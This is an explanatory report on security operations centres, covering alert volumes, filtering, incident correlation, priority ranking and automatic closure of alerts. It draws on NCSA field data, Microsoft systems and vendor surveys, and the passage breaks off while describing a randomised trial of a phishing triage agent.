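# Automation and human sign-off in cyber incident response: pre-authorised playbooks and defender workload

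## How a security operations centre works and where its workload comes from

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. The team works from alerts, which are automated notices that some activity may be an attack. Analysts decide which alerts matter, find out what happened and limit the damage.

Most security operations centres receive more alerts than their analysts can investigate, and an attacker can often spread through a network before anyone opens the first alert. Security teams have therefore handed parts of the job to software. Some of it groups or ranks alerts, some gathers evidence and suggests a response, and some carries out actions that a manager approved in advance. Sign-off, a person's approval of a particular action or verdict, catches some of the software's mistakes but takes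 time. Whether automation reduces analysts' workload depends a good deal on which steps require sign-off and how much of the software's work people have to check and repair.

A security operations centre uses several layers of tools. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic or individual machines for signs of attack and raise alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does this on laptops and servers, and can disconnect an infected one from the network. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs and alerts from across the organisation and lets analysts search them. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects the other tools and runs playbooks, which are written or machine-readable procedures for a given kind of incident.

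Analysts usually work in three tiers, though no formal standard prescribes this. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier of people with up to two years' experience who follow documented playbooks, a second tier who connect evidence across systems, and a third tier of specialists with six or more years' experience. Authority tends to rise with the tier. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper on a chatbot for security staff, described tier-1 analysts who spent half their shift on triage and had little or no authority to act on what they found. They passed their findings to higher tiers, and each handover can delay the response.

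### One attack, from first alert to closed case

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs an attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, whose SOC has nine members. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. At 03:44 the attacker downloaded three files, and the server began scanning machines elsewhere on the internet, 250 of them within five seconds. The network monitor produced no alert for the break-in, and the first alert came only with this burst of scanning.

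Detection took two minutes. Triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless or needs investigation, and how soon, took far longer. At 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert, an analyst recognised the incident and contained it by blocking all traffic to and from the server. (An incident is one or more related alerts that the team handles as a single case, and containment is an action that limits an attacker.) By that time the attack had produced 1,101 alerts. The monitor raised 17,839 alerts in total that day. Night staffing may explain part of the delay, because the SOC runs around the clock with fewer people outside working hours, and it discovers attacks most often between eight and ten in the morning.

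The investigation continued long after the block. At about 08:10 the team got outside confirmation that one of the files was malicious, so the analyst had cut the server off an hour before anyone could be sure. During the day the team extracted the attacker's addresses from the logs, and at about 18:00 it closed outside access to the database software on certain other servers. Recovery needed help from other teams. The analysts did not have an image of the server to examine until 23 December. Six weeks is an ordinary length for an investigation there. Among the 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates, the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

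In practice, incident response follows the textbook order (detect, triage, investigate, contain, recover) only loosely, and official guidance has also moved away from a strict sequence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) now ties incident response to all six functions of its general cybersecurity framework and asks organisations to build it into their ordinary operations.

Triaging an alert requires a small investigation. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC. The analysts were to dismiss harmless scans, minor policy violations and failed attacks on internet-facing machines, and to escalate to tier 2 anything that looked like a successful attack. Ideally, an analyst checks four things in order: whether the alert is relevant to the customer, what other alerts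 surround it, how the internal machine normally behaves, and whether there is evidence of an attack and of its success. In an earlier evaluation, following that order raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. Left to themselves, the five analysts often relied on assumptions and skipped relevant evidence. The researchers had to plant ten attacks in the SOC's data because real ones were too rare to study.

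### Why most alerts lead nowhere

The rarity of malicious events shapes a SOC's work more than anything else. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- True alerts: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Precision, the share of malicious verdicts that are right: 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1%

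Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If a million events include 100 attacks, about 99 of every 100 alerts will be false. Raising the detector's recall (the share of attacks it catches) to 100% would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-flag rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would still leave about 1,000 false alerts and a precision (the share of alerts that are true) of 9%. For half of its alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 10,000.

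In their research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit the security researcher Axelsson with formalising this base-rate problem. They also report a field measurement in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, which on its face is a hundred times worse than the worked example.

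In this measurement, also from NCSA, Yang and colleagues counted an attack as "true" only if it succeeded. Of the 14.4 million network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, 1,114 came from successful attacks, and another 27% came from real attackers who failed. The 1,114 alerts came from just three incidents, with 1,101 from the database break-in alone. If that attacker had triggered few alerts after getting in, the share of alerts from successful attacks would have been closer to one in a million.

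The largest group, 49%, consisted of what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the cause was legitimate. Security testers engaged by the centre set off 2.7 million of these. Nobody could confidently explain the remaining 24%. Benign triggers matter for automation because a more accurate detector does not remove them. The rule has already worked as intended, and an analyst dismisses the alert by knowing something about the organisation, such as who is running a scanner. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* that mainstream tools often cannot supply such context.

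Four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 were discovered through users or other channels, with no useful network alert. These figures come from one research centre with a deliberately open network, and they exclude alerts from individual computers. A company behind a strict firewall would see a different mix of alerts.

### What counts as workload

Defender workload is all the time and mental effort that defence demands, including checking, repairing and maintaining the tools. No single number measures all of it. Minutes per case is the most common measure, and Casoria and colleagues split it into the time from alert to pick-up, the time to complete the analysis, and the time from identifying an incident to handing it over for response. This separates waiting from working, which are different problems. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports on 250 practitioners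 and managers for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs. Their alerts wait an average of 55 minutes (median 23) before anyone picks them up, and a thorough investigation then takes an average of 75 minutes (median about 45). By comparison, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, criminals need an average of 29 minutes to move from a first foothold to other systems.

Another measure is the share of alerts that nobody investigates. A centre can lower this share by switching off detection rules, but doing so also reduces its coverage. Forty per cent of Kohgadai's respondents had switched off a rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to follow up its alerts.

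A tired analyst may also make worse decisions. Ndichu and colleagues define this decline as accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy at a later hour, but it is seldom measured. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) cites a US Air Force experiment in which detection began to slip in under 20 minutes. Its 20 participants worked 40-minute sessions on a simplified task, whereas military defenders work days of about ten hours. In the same researchers' own simulation, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023), performance improved over time under a constant heavy load and fell when the load climbed during the session. Surges may therefore do more harm than long hours, but neither experiment covers a full shift. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes a benchmark of a Dropzone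 AI product in which people working by hand were 29% less thorough on their second case than on their first. The article attributes this to fatigue, but the second case was a different kind of alert and may have been harder.

Researchers mostly measure mental effort by asking people about it. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task after finishing it. Hart and Staveland developed it at NASA in the 1980s (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026). *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), which used it with people probing vulnerable websites, lists its six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The index can show that a tool has made the remaining work harder even though it saves time.

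Vendors use the term "alert fatigue" loosely. Ndichu and colleagues say it sets in when the share of alerts left uninvestigated, the false-positive rate or the loss of accuracy exceeds what a given site can tolerate. Albanese and colleagues say analysts tire and find the job unrewarding because they repeat the same procedure on alarms that are mostly false.

A tool can remove work, move it to another person or a later date, or create new work, and a single tool can do all three. From 2020 NCSA removed work with a router that automatically blocked the addresses behind certain high-confidence alerts. It dealt with 44.9% of alerts without an analyst, which still left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. NCSA's monitor moved work when, to reduce the number of alerts, it combined many scanning alerts into one summary and dropped the list of machines scanned. Anyone who later needed that list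 had to rebuild it from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years. AI tools can create work by raising false alarms. On Dropzone AI's *SANS 2025 AI Survey Report* page, 66% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, say AI tools generate excessive false positives. People may also have to check a language model's output and redo what it got wrong. Casoria and colleagues included the time spent on both in their economic model, and most of the deployments they simulated lost money.

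### How many alerts, and how many nobody opens

Nearly all the current figures come from companies that sell products meant to reduce the workload. Prophet Security is one and Dropzone AI is another. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported Dropzone AI's survey in November. Crogl, which also sells AI agents, commissioned a survey from the Ponemon Institute, and CIO Dive covered it. Vectra AI (2026), a network-detection vendor, published its own survey in February, and Techzine reported the alert counts. *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (Security Boulevard, 2025) is the source for the figures from Illumio, another network security firm.

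| Vendor behind the survey | Reported by | Respondents | Alerts a day | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2026 | Kohgadai | 250 | median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% |
| Dropzone AI, 2026 | Kelly | – | – | 55% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | Techzine | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Crogl, 2026 | CIO Dive | 649 | 4,330 | 63% |
| Illumio, 2025 | Security Boulevard | 1,150 | over 2,000 at 67% of teams | – |

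A range from 28% to 63% is too wide to summarise with an average. It is wide partly because people count different things. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on attack investigation, reports that in December 2025 a working SOC received thousands of raw alerts a day, of which hundreds still needed a person after filtering and the removal of duplicates. Two respondents at that SOC could both answer accurately and differ tenfold, depending on whether they counted alerts before or after filtering. (Over half of the alerts the researchers sampled were of a kind the SOC had not seen before, so past cases offered little help.) Averages also mislead because a few very large organisations raise Prophet's mean to ten times its median.

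Converting the Prophet figures into analyst hours gives a rough check on them. At the median, investigating 78% of 100 daily alerts for 45 minutes each takes about 58 hours, or seven analysts working full shifts on nothing else, which is plausible. At the mean, investigating 72% of 1,000 daily alerts for 75 minutes each would occupy more than 110 analysts every day. Only 22% of the SOCs have teams of more than 100, so many of the alerts counted as investigated must get only a quick look.

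What happens to the rest is less certain, though 60% of Kohgadai's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Fewer alerts may not mean less work. Vectra's respondents reported a fall from 3,832 alerts a day in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, but the hours they spent on triage did not fall.

### Where automation can enter

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% have built them into a defined workflow. These uses can differ greatly depending on which part of the work the software takes over. AI can enter the work at five points, and the break-in at NCSA illustrates each.

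Grouping would have combined 1,101 alerts into one incident on one server. Judging means deciding whether that incident is malicious or benign, ideally soon enough to wake somebody. Investigating covers the log searches and file checks that occupied the team for the rest of the day. A tool that proposes would have shown an analyst the option of cutting off the server, along with the evidence for it. Acting means cutting off the server without waiting for sign-off.

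NCSA already automated its response in one narrow case. While the compromised server was still running unnoticed, the router automatically blocked the attacker's separate scan of at least 35 machines inside the network. The SOC has since used the attack to write a rule to block the kind of web login attempt that accounted for 1,069 of the 1,101 alerts.

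## Filtering alerts and grouping them into incidents

Software can shorten an analyst's queue before anyone ranks or judges the alerts. Filtering removes alerts that are very likely harmless. Correlation groups alerts that appear to belong to the same attack, so that an analyst opens one incident instead of dozens of alerts. Mistakes in either step can go unnoticed, because a removed alert never reaches an analyst and a badly grouped one arrives as part of the wrong incident.

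### Suppressing alerts without losing attacks

A filter either passes an alert on or suppresses it. Ndichu and colleagues frame the design goal as suppressing as many alerts as possible while keeping the false-negative rate, here the share of malicious alerts that the filter suppresses, within a fixed limit. In production systems, that limit is typically below 2%.

Overall accuracy would be a useless target, because a filter that suppressed every NCSA alert would have been right about 99.99% of the time, if only successful attacks count as misses. It also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, while a harmless alert that gets through takes an analyst a few minutes and a suppressed attack can cause enormous losses. Suppose that checking an alert costs $50 and missing an attack costs $4.88 million, IBM's 2024 figure for the average breach. Suppressing an alert then saves money on average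 only if the chance that it is malicious is below 50 ÷ 4,880,000, or about 1 in 98,000. Real filters can be less strict, because many attacks set off several alerts and one may be enough to expose the attack.

For the same reason, a limit on the share of true alerts a filter may suppress can be misleading. At NCSA, two of the three successful attacks together produced only 13 of the 1,114 true alerts. A filter could suppress all 13 (1.2%), stay within a 2% limit and still miss both attacks. It would be safer to limit the number of attacks missed entirely.

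Two of the better-known enterprise results come from studies led by Tao Ban, a co-author of the survey by Ndichu and colleagues. In 2021 his team tested a screening model on alerts from a company's SOC. For the most critical class of alerts, the model reached a recall of 99.598% and wrongly flagged 0.001% of the rest. That false-positive rate is a tenth of the one-in-10,000 rate at which half of the flagged events in the earlier worked example would be real attacks. However, the test covered only one company, and the team did not publish the features the model used. In *Breaking Alert Fatigue* (2023), Ban, Takahashi and colleagues split the problem into filtering and correlation. Their filter weights some errors more heavily than others to cope with the rarity of real attacks, and it cut false positives in enterprise logs by 53%. They did not track the filter's performance over time, which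 matters because both attacks and harmless software change.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that reduced the alerts shown to analysts in a working SOC by 61% over six months, with a false-negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts. The system learns from how analysts handled earlier alerts. If analysts' decisions are also used to measure its accuracy, suppressing an attack that they habitually dismiss will count as correct.

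Switching off noisy detection rules is cruder than any of these, but it can work very well. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) took 24.5 million alerts that a SOC had collected from an educational institution over five weeks and applied the kind of rule filters the SOC itself uses. Tuning alone cut irrelevant alerts by 99.6%, to some 2,600 a day. But they applied the filters in hindsight, to a period with no real incidents, and the only attacks in the data were ten that the researchers had replayed. A rule that produced only irrelevant alerts in those five weeks might still detect a later intrusion.

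### How correlation builds an incident

Freitas and Gharib (2024) give an unusually full account of GraphWeaver, a correlation system that Microsoft runs for hundreds of thousands of organisations. It regroups their alerts every few minutes.

The software first extracts the entities each alert concerns, such as users, computers, files and internet addresses (GraphWeaver uses 17 types). It then links any two alerts from the same organisation that share an entity, if they are close enough in time. Alerts about the same computer or user can be up to 24 hours apart, and alerts about the same email up to 48 hours. Alerts about the same internet address can be at most eight hours apart, presumably because many people can share an address and addresses get reassigned.

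Take six alerts from one day, simplified from the kind of attack a SOC might see:

| Time | Alert | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Email with a suspicious attachment | user Ana, file invoice.exe |
| 09:10 | Unknown program contacts an outside address | file invoice.exe, computer PC-14, address X |
| 09:25 | Computer scans the internal network | computer PC-14 |
| 11:40 | Unusual administrator login | computer PC-14, server FS-2, account "backup" |
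| 14:05 | New archive of unusual size | server FS-2, account "backup" |
| 23:30 | Large upload to an outside address | server FS-2, address X |

The file links the email to the unknown program. PC-14 links the program, the scan and the login to one another, and FS-2 does the same for the login, the archive and the upload. Address X appears in alerts at 09:10 and 23:30, but these are more than 14 hours apart, so the software rejects that link and keeps the other seven.

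The alerts and links now form a graph, and the software treats each connected piece of it as one incident. Here, all six alerts are connected, so they form a single incident. Five links are enough to connect six alerts, so GraphWeaver discards the other two to save storage. A summary of the incident might read: "Phishing email to Ana, takeover of PC-14, misuse of the backup account, files uploaded from FS-2." The email and the upload share no entity, and an analyst who opened either alert alone would have had little reason to think of the other.

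Real attacks do not always set off an alert at every step. *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (Silva, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack staged in a test network. The phishing email set off no alert. When the malicious program connected to the attacker, both machine-learning models rated the traffic as normal, and only a simple rule about non-web traffic on a web port caught it.

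### Splitting one attack and merging several

Suppose the attacker in the example waits a day after the scan before logging in to FS-2. The 24-hour window for PC-14 has then expired, so the software creates two incidents of three alerts each. An analyst could clean up the laptop and close the first incident without learning about the server.

New malware can also split an incident. GraphWeaver keeps a link between alerts that share a file only if Microsoft's threat intelligence lists the file as malicious. If invoice.exe is too new to be on the list, the email drops out of the incident, and nothing in the case prompts the analyst to ask who else received it.

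Filtering can also split an incident. The login is the only alert that connects the laptop to the server. Most unusual logins are harmless, so a filter might well suppress this one. The attack would then appear as two separate incidents, even though the filter had removed only one alert in six. If the 09:25 alert had included a list of scanned machines, a kind of list that NCSA's monitor drops, there would have been a second connection through FS-2.

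The opposite error is merging unrelated alerts into one incident. For example, a security scanner might check FS-2 and 300 other machines every night, setting off an alert on each. These alerts all share the scanner's address, and one of them is on FS-2, which was also involved in the theft, so the alerts from 300 healthy machines would be added to the theft incident. Freitas and Gharib call the extreme case a "black hole", in which nearly all of an organisation's alerts collapse into one incident. They also warn that false links can lead to action against legitimate users and devices.

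GraphWeaver guards against this by limiting noisy detectors. Nearly half of all alerts come from detectors that customers wrote themselves, and some of these produce thousands a day. GraphWeaver can group a detector's alerts with those from other detectors only if the detector averages fewer than 20 alerts a day and less than 6% of the organisation's total, and if its alerts contain only a few distinct entities. It can still group a noisier detector's alerts with one another.

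Longer time windows prevent the system from splitting one incident into several, but they also cause it to merge separate incidents. No setting removes both errors, so Microsoft's researchers keep adjusting the windows by studying which links the system accepted and rejected.

Microsoft estimates that 99% of links are correct, based on customer feedback and a review of thousands of links. Checking existing links does little to measure how many are missing. The share of incidents with no wrong links can also be well below 99%, because large incidents contain many links. An incident with 50 alerts needs 49 links, and if each is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 49 are right with probability 0.99^49, or about 61%. The true figure may be higher, since mistakes probably cluster around a few bad detectors.

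### Rules and learned sequences

GraphWeaver is largely rule-based, with experts choosing the entity types and safety checks and setting the initial time windows. Such rules are easy to inspect, and grouping alerts by shared entities seems to have some advantage over grouping them by timing alone. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) compared a graph-based method with one that joined alerts close together in time. The graph-based groups were slightly purer, and the time-based ones more often mixed different attacks.

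Sequence-learning methods look for patterns that nobody has defined in advance. Silva and colleagues' system searches for the most common and the rarest combinations of alert types within one- and five-minute windows. These windows suit a fast scan but are too short to link a phishing email in the morning to a theft that evening.

Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues (2022) tested *DeepCASE*, which groups security events by the events that preceded them, on 10.5 million events from 20 organisations over five months. For each event, DeepCASE takes up to ten earlier events from the same machine within the past day. A neural network predicts the event from this history, and the weight it gives each earlier event indicates its relevance. DeepCASE then clusters events with similar weighted histories. An analyst inspects ten examples from each cluster and gives the whole cluster the highest risk level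 found among them. DeepCASE automatically assigns that risk level to later events that match the cluster, and sends events that match no cluster to the analyst.

The researchers used the first month to build 1,642 clusters and the other four to test them. During the test, 86.72% of events matched a known cluster. The well-known figure of a 90.53% reduction in workload comes from counting inspections:

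- Events in the four months: about 7.03 million
- Examples to inspect from new clusters: 51,800
- Events that fitted no cluster: about 614,000
- Share left for analysts: 665,800 ÷ 7.03 million, or 9.47%

The reduction is measured against an analyst who opens every event, but nobody worked that way. An existing triage system had already picked out 2.7 million of the 10.5 million events as likely attacks. Analysts would still have to make about 280 inspections a day at each organisation. The count also assumes that an automatically labelled event needs no further work. DeepCASE labelled about 164,000 events as high risk or as attacks, and someone would presumably have to follow these up. Including them would lower the reduction to about 88%. Only a tenth of them belonged in those two categories, although the "attack" label on its own was right 93% of the time. The researchers simulated the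 analyst from existing labels and did not measure anyone's time.

DeepCASE gave only 47 events a risk level below the true one, less than 0.001% of those it labelled. That percentage is so low partly because most labelled events were harmless, but even among events of medium risk or higher the rate was only about 0.13%. One event it labelled as informational was the first sign of a known backdoor, though it did label another step of the same attack as an attack. DeepCASE was weaker on clusters that contained events of different risk levels. About one cluster in seven was mixed in this way, and together these held a third of all clustered events. An analyst who reviewed ten examples from a mixed cluster had an 85% chance of choosing the right cautious label, and raising that to 95% took 95 examples.

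Van Ede and colleagues also ran simpler methods on the same data:

| Method | Events covered | Fewer inspections | Covered events rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCASE | 91% | 91% | under 0.001% |
| One alert a day for each repeated event | 100% | 88% | 1.34% |
| AlienVault expert rules | 37% | 31% | 0.16% |
| Sigma expert rules | 25% | 23% | 0.17% |

Grouping a day's repeated alerts into one saved almost as many inspections as the neural network did. But the grouping underrated far more events, and an analyst had to either wait until the day was over or decide on partial evidence. The expert rules were right more than 99% of the time where they applied, but they did not cover most events. Rules and learning therefore complement each other fairly well, and van Ede and colleagues suggest combining them.

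DeepCASE did less well on noisy data. Teuwen and colleagues ran it on their own 24.5 million alerts, and if it could not place a harmless alert, they counted that alert as work for an analyst. Without tuning, DeepCASE left more harmless alerts for analysts and retrieved fewer of the real attack alerts, probably because a detector that fires constantly can fill all ten places in a machine's history and push out the events that matter. Turning off noisy rules, an older method, improved the results. The experiment cannot show how DeepCASE would do in deployment, because the team copied some attack alerts into the training data to give it something to learn from.

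### Provenance graphs and the shortage of field tests

A shared computer is weak evidence that two alerts belong together, since hundreds of unrelated things happen on a computer every day. Provenance methods record which program started which process, which process wrote which file and where each connection went, then trace an alert backwards and forwards through that record to find causal links. In the example, the record could show that invoice.exe launched the scan.

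The record can become unmanageably large. A browser may read and write thousands of files in a day, and every file it writes then appears to depend on every file it has read. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) addressed this early on in *NoDoze*, which uses an alert's context and history to decide which parts of the graph deserve attention. Ndichu and colleagues report that NoDoze removed over 99% of the graph on synthetic attacks, with a precision of 0.91. However, a pruned graph can hide a rare path that the attacker took. Recording also uses processor capacity, 7–8% on each machine in the case of WATSON, another provenance system. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on attack graphs and intrusion detection, finds only a few studies that address real-time detection, probably because the graphs are slow to build at scale.

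Provenance methods have the best benchmark scores of the three families, but the least evidence from working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of alert screening by where the testing took place. Nine used real SOC data or a live deployment, but none of these was among the 30 correlation studies. Of those 30, 29 relied on public datasets or simulated attacks, and one had only preliminary evidence. Nine of the 11 correlation studies they describe in detail used recordings from a single programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Those recordings consist mainly of Linux activity, so they provide little evidence about Windows laptops or cloud services. Only a minority of graph-learning papers report processing delay, memory use or analyst time saved.

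The zero partly reflects how the survey counts studies, since it files DeepCASE under filtering and does not count GraphWeaver's deployment. But the evidence for filtering is also weaker than its five top-graded studies suggest. Three of them share authors with the survey, although other co-authors did the grading. The other two are DeepCASE, which used a simulated analyst, and the NCSA measurement, which did not test a filter.

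### Whether a shorter queue means less work

Correlation turned the six alerts in the example into one incident, which shortens the queue by 83% but reduces the work by less. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to open a case and look up the machines and people involved, and five minutes to read the evidence behind each alert. Six separate alerts take 90 minutes. One incident takes 40, plus perhaps five to check that the alerts belong together, so grouping halves the work.

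Grouping saves more effort when the alerts are alike. The web login attempts in the NCSA break-in were nearly identical, so grouping them would save nearly all the effort, because reading one tells an analyst almost everything about the rest. If an incident contains 20 different alerts from five machines, the analyst still has to read all 20, and has to split the incident up again if some were included by mistake.

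Researchers have few alternatives to such made-up minutes. GraphWeaver reduced Microsoft's rate of single-alert incidents by 7%, and Freitas and Gharib say this saves millions of investigation hours a year, but they report no timings. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a way of scoring alerts by the activity around them. They assumed every alert takes equally long to triage because they knew of no accepted model of triage time. They also chose to score alerts instead of whole computers or users. An analyst who sees that a computer is high-risk still has to go through the same alerts to find out why.

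An incident's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, point out that a broad incident may be ransomware spreading through a company or a noisy detector firing repeatedly. They cite earlier work in which large organisations faced up to 232 incidents a day after grouping their alerts, and never resolved 51% of them.

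Grouping may not save any hours for a team that leaves half its queue unopened, because analysts who finish one incident move on to another that would otherwise have waited. This could partly explain why Vectra's respondents reported fewer alerts but no less time spent on triage. The team would still benefit, because it would get to more of its alerts in the same working day.

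## Ranking the queue and judging alerts automatically

Software can help with a long queue by ranking the incidents, so that analysts open the most urgent ones first, or by classifying each one and closing those it labels benign. Ranking keeps every incident in the queue, and one near the bottom can move up if new alerts are added to it. Closing an incident as benign usually ends the case, and analysts may never look at it again.

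How urgently an alert needs attention is a separate question from whether it is malicious. A trivial infection on a spare laptop should be judged malicious but ranked low, while an unexplained login to the payroll server should be ranked high before anyone knows whether it is malicious. The distinction matters less for a team that never finishes its queue. If analysts get through only half of it, ranking an incident in the bottom half has much the same effect as closing it.

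### What goes into a ranking score

The simplest queues sort alerts by arrival time or by severity, a label that the detection tool attaches to each alert. Severity describes how bad the event would be if it were real, but not how likely it is to be real, so analysts can lose hours to alarming but unreliable alerts. Ranking by confidence that the event is real pushes down serious attacks that are hard to detect with certainty. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) criticises ranking by severity, ranking by confidence, and the common compromise of a weighted sum of the two with weights chosen by intuition.

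It makes more sense to rank alerts by expected loss, which is the probability that an alert is an attack multiplied by what the attack would cost. Suppose one alert has a 2% chance of being an attack that would cost $100,000, and another has a 90% chance of being one that would cost $5,000. The expected losses are $2,000 and $4,500, so the second alert should come first, although a severity ranking would put it second. However, a SOC rarely knows either the probability or the cost well.

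In practice, priority scores use many indirect signs. Microsoft says the inputs to the score in its Defender security product include severity, the importance of the affected machines and accounts, the rarity of the alert type, links to ransomware or state-backed groups, and the attack techniques involved, catalogued in MITRE's public ATT&CK list.

A system can also learn to rank alerts from past cases. *CORTEX* (2025) cites ALERTPRO, which does this with reinforcement learning. It warns that purely statistical models can fail on new patterns and need a large, constantly maintained history. Past cases record what analysts did, which is a poor guide to urgency if they ignored half the queue.

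### How Microsoft's ranking works

Adaptive Incident Prioritization (AIP), which Freitas and colleagues described in July 2026, ranks incidents without learning from analysts' decisions. It adapts BM25, a formula search engines use to rank documents, by treating each incident as a document and its "components" as the words. A component might be a particular detector, a high severity label, an ATT&CK technique or the involvement of a critical server.

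The score depends on how rare each component is and how often it occurs in the incident:

- Rarity: log((N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)), where N is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and n the number that contain the component
- Count, in an incident of average size: 3f ÷ (f + 2), where f is how often the component occurs
- Incident score: rarity × count × an expert adjustment, added up over all the different components

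A component found in one incident in 10,000 has about four times the rarity score of one found in one incident in ten. The count score rises slowly, from 1 for a single occurrence to 2.5 for ten, and never exceeds 3. One occurrence of the rarer component therefore outweighs ten of the common one. If the nightly scanner in the earlier example set off 300 identical alerts, together they would weigh less than three times as much as one. Each occurrence counts for somewhat less in larger incidents.

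Rare alerts are not always urgent. A customer's custom detection rule may attach a rare technique label to something trivial, and one alert in Microsoft's data carried 94 such labels. AIP counts only the three rarest components of each kind in any alert. Microsoft's security researchers can also multiply a component's weight by anything from 0.1 to 2, and they mostly lower it. A component absent from AIP's training data adds nothing until a later training run includes it. Training runs daily, so a new detector's alerts may briefly rank too low.

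Because the score is a sum, Defender can show an analyst the terms that contributed most to it. The displayed score is capped at 100, and scores above 85 appear in red. AIP usually updates a score within seconds of a new alert being added to the incident.

To evaluate the ranking, security experts went through the full queues of 1,000 customer organisations and picked out the incidents that deserved attention first, without seeing any system's scores. Freitas and colleagues then measured how many of each method's top ten were also in the experts' top ten:

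| Ordering | Overlap with the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Arrival time | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Highest severity | 52.1% |
| BM25 alone | 78.6% |
| BM25 with expert adjustments | 90.3% |
| AIP | 92.8% |

Most of the improvement over plain BM25 came from hand-written adjustments. Security researchers wrote both the adjustments and the reference rankings, so part of the 92.8% may reflect shared professional habits. Microsoft has not published the adjustments, so nobody outside the company can check how they would suit a different organisation.

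It is less clear whether the ranking helps analysts catch attacks sooner. In 473,000 daily queues, analysts opened the alert details of AIP's top ten 5.8% more often than those of the ten that severity would have put first. But the analysts saw the queues in AIP's order, and people tend to click on what is at the top. Freitas and colleagues say the figure does not show a causal effect on productivity. Users kept the default order in 97.4% of sessions, so it rarely bothered them enough to change it. In a survey of 17 customers, ten said the scores reflected priority, six said they partly did and one said they did not.

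### From a score to a verdict

Closing alerts automatically requires a cost-based threshold like the one worked out earlier for filters. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the general formula. An analyst should investigate if the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a needless investigation ÷ (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed attack).

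If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

The formula works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the alerts given a 9% chance really are attacks. Many machine-learning scores are not calibrated. AIP's score is not meant to be a probability, so a score of 5 does not show that an incident has a 95% chance of being safe to close. People can also misread a calibrated probability, for example by dismissing an alert with a 30% chance of being malicious even though that is far above the 9% threshold. In a simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir, which did not test real analysts, missed attacks rose sharply when the simulated analysts trusted uncalibrated scores and investigated only alerts scored above 70%.

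### A randomised trial with phishing emails

Employees' reports of suspicious emails are a natural place to try automatic closure. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the reported emails are harmless. The company introduced an AI agent for this work in March 2025 and later made it generally available. The agent closes the reports it classifies as harmless and leaves the rest for an analyst.

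The best experimental evidence comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. He recruited 167 outside security analysts and randomly assigned each to one of three groups:

- 52 analysts worked unaided, with the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the ones it judged malicious first.
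- 59 had their emails in the same kind of order but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, using screenshots, message files, lists of links and harmless copies of attachments. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, and experts judged 11 of the 93 malicious. Analysts earned up to $85, depending on speed and accuracy, and catching a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

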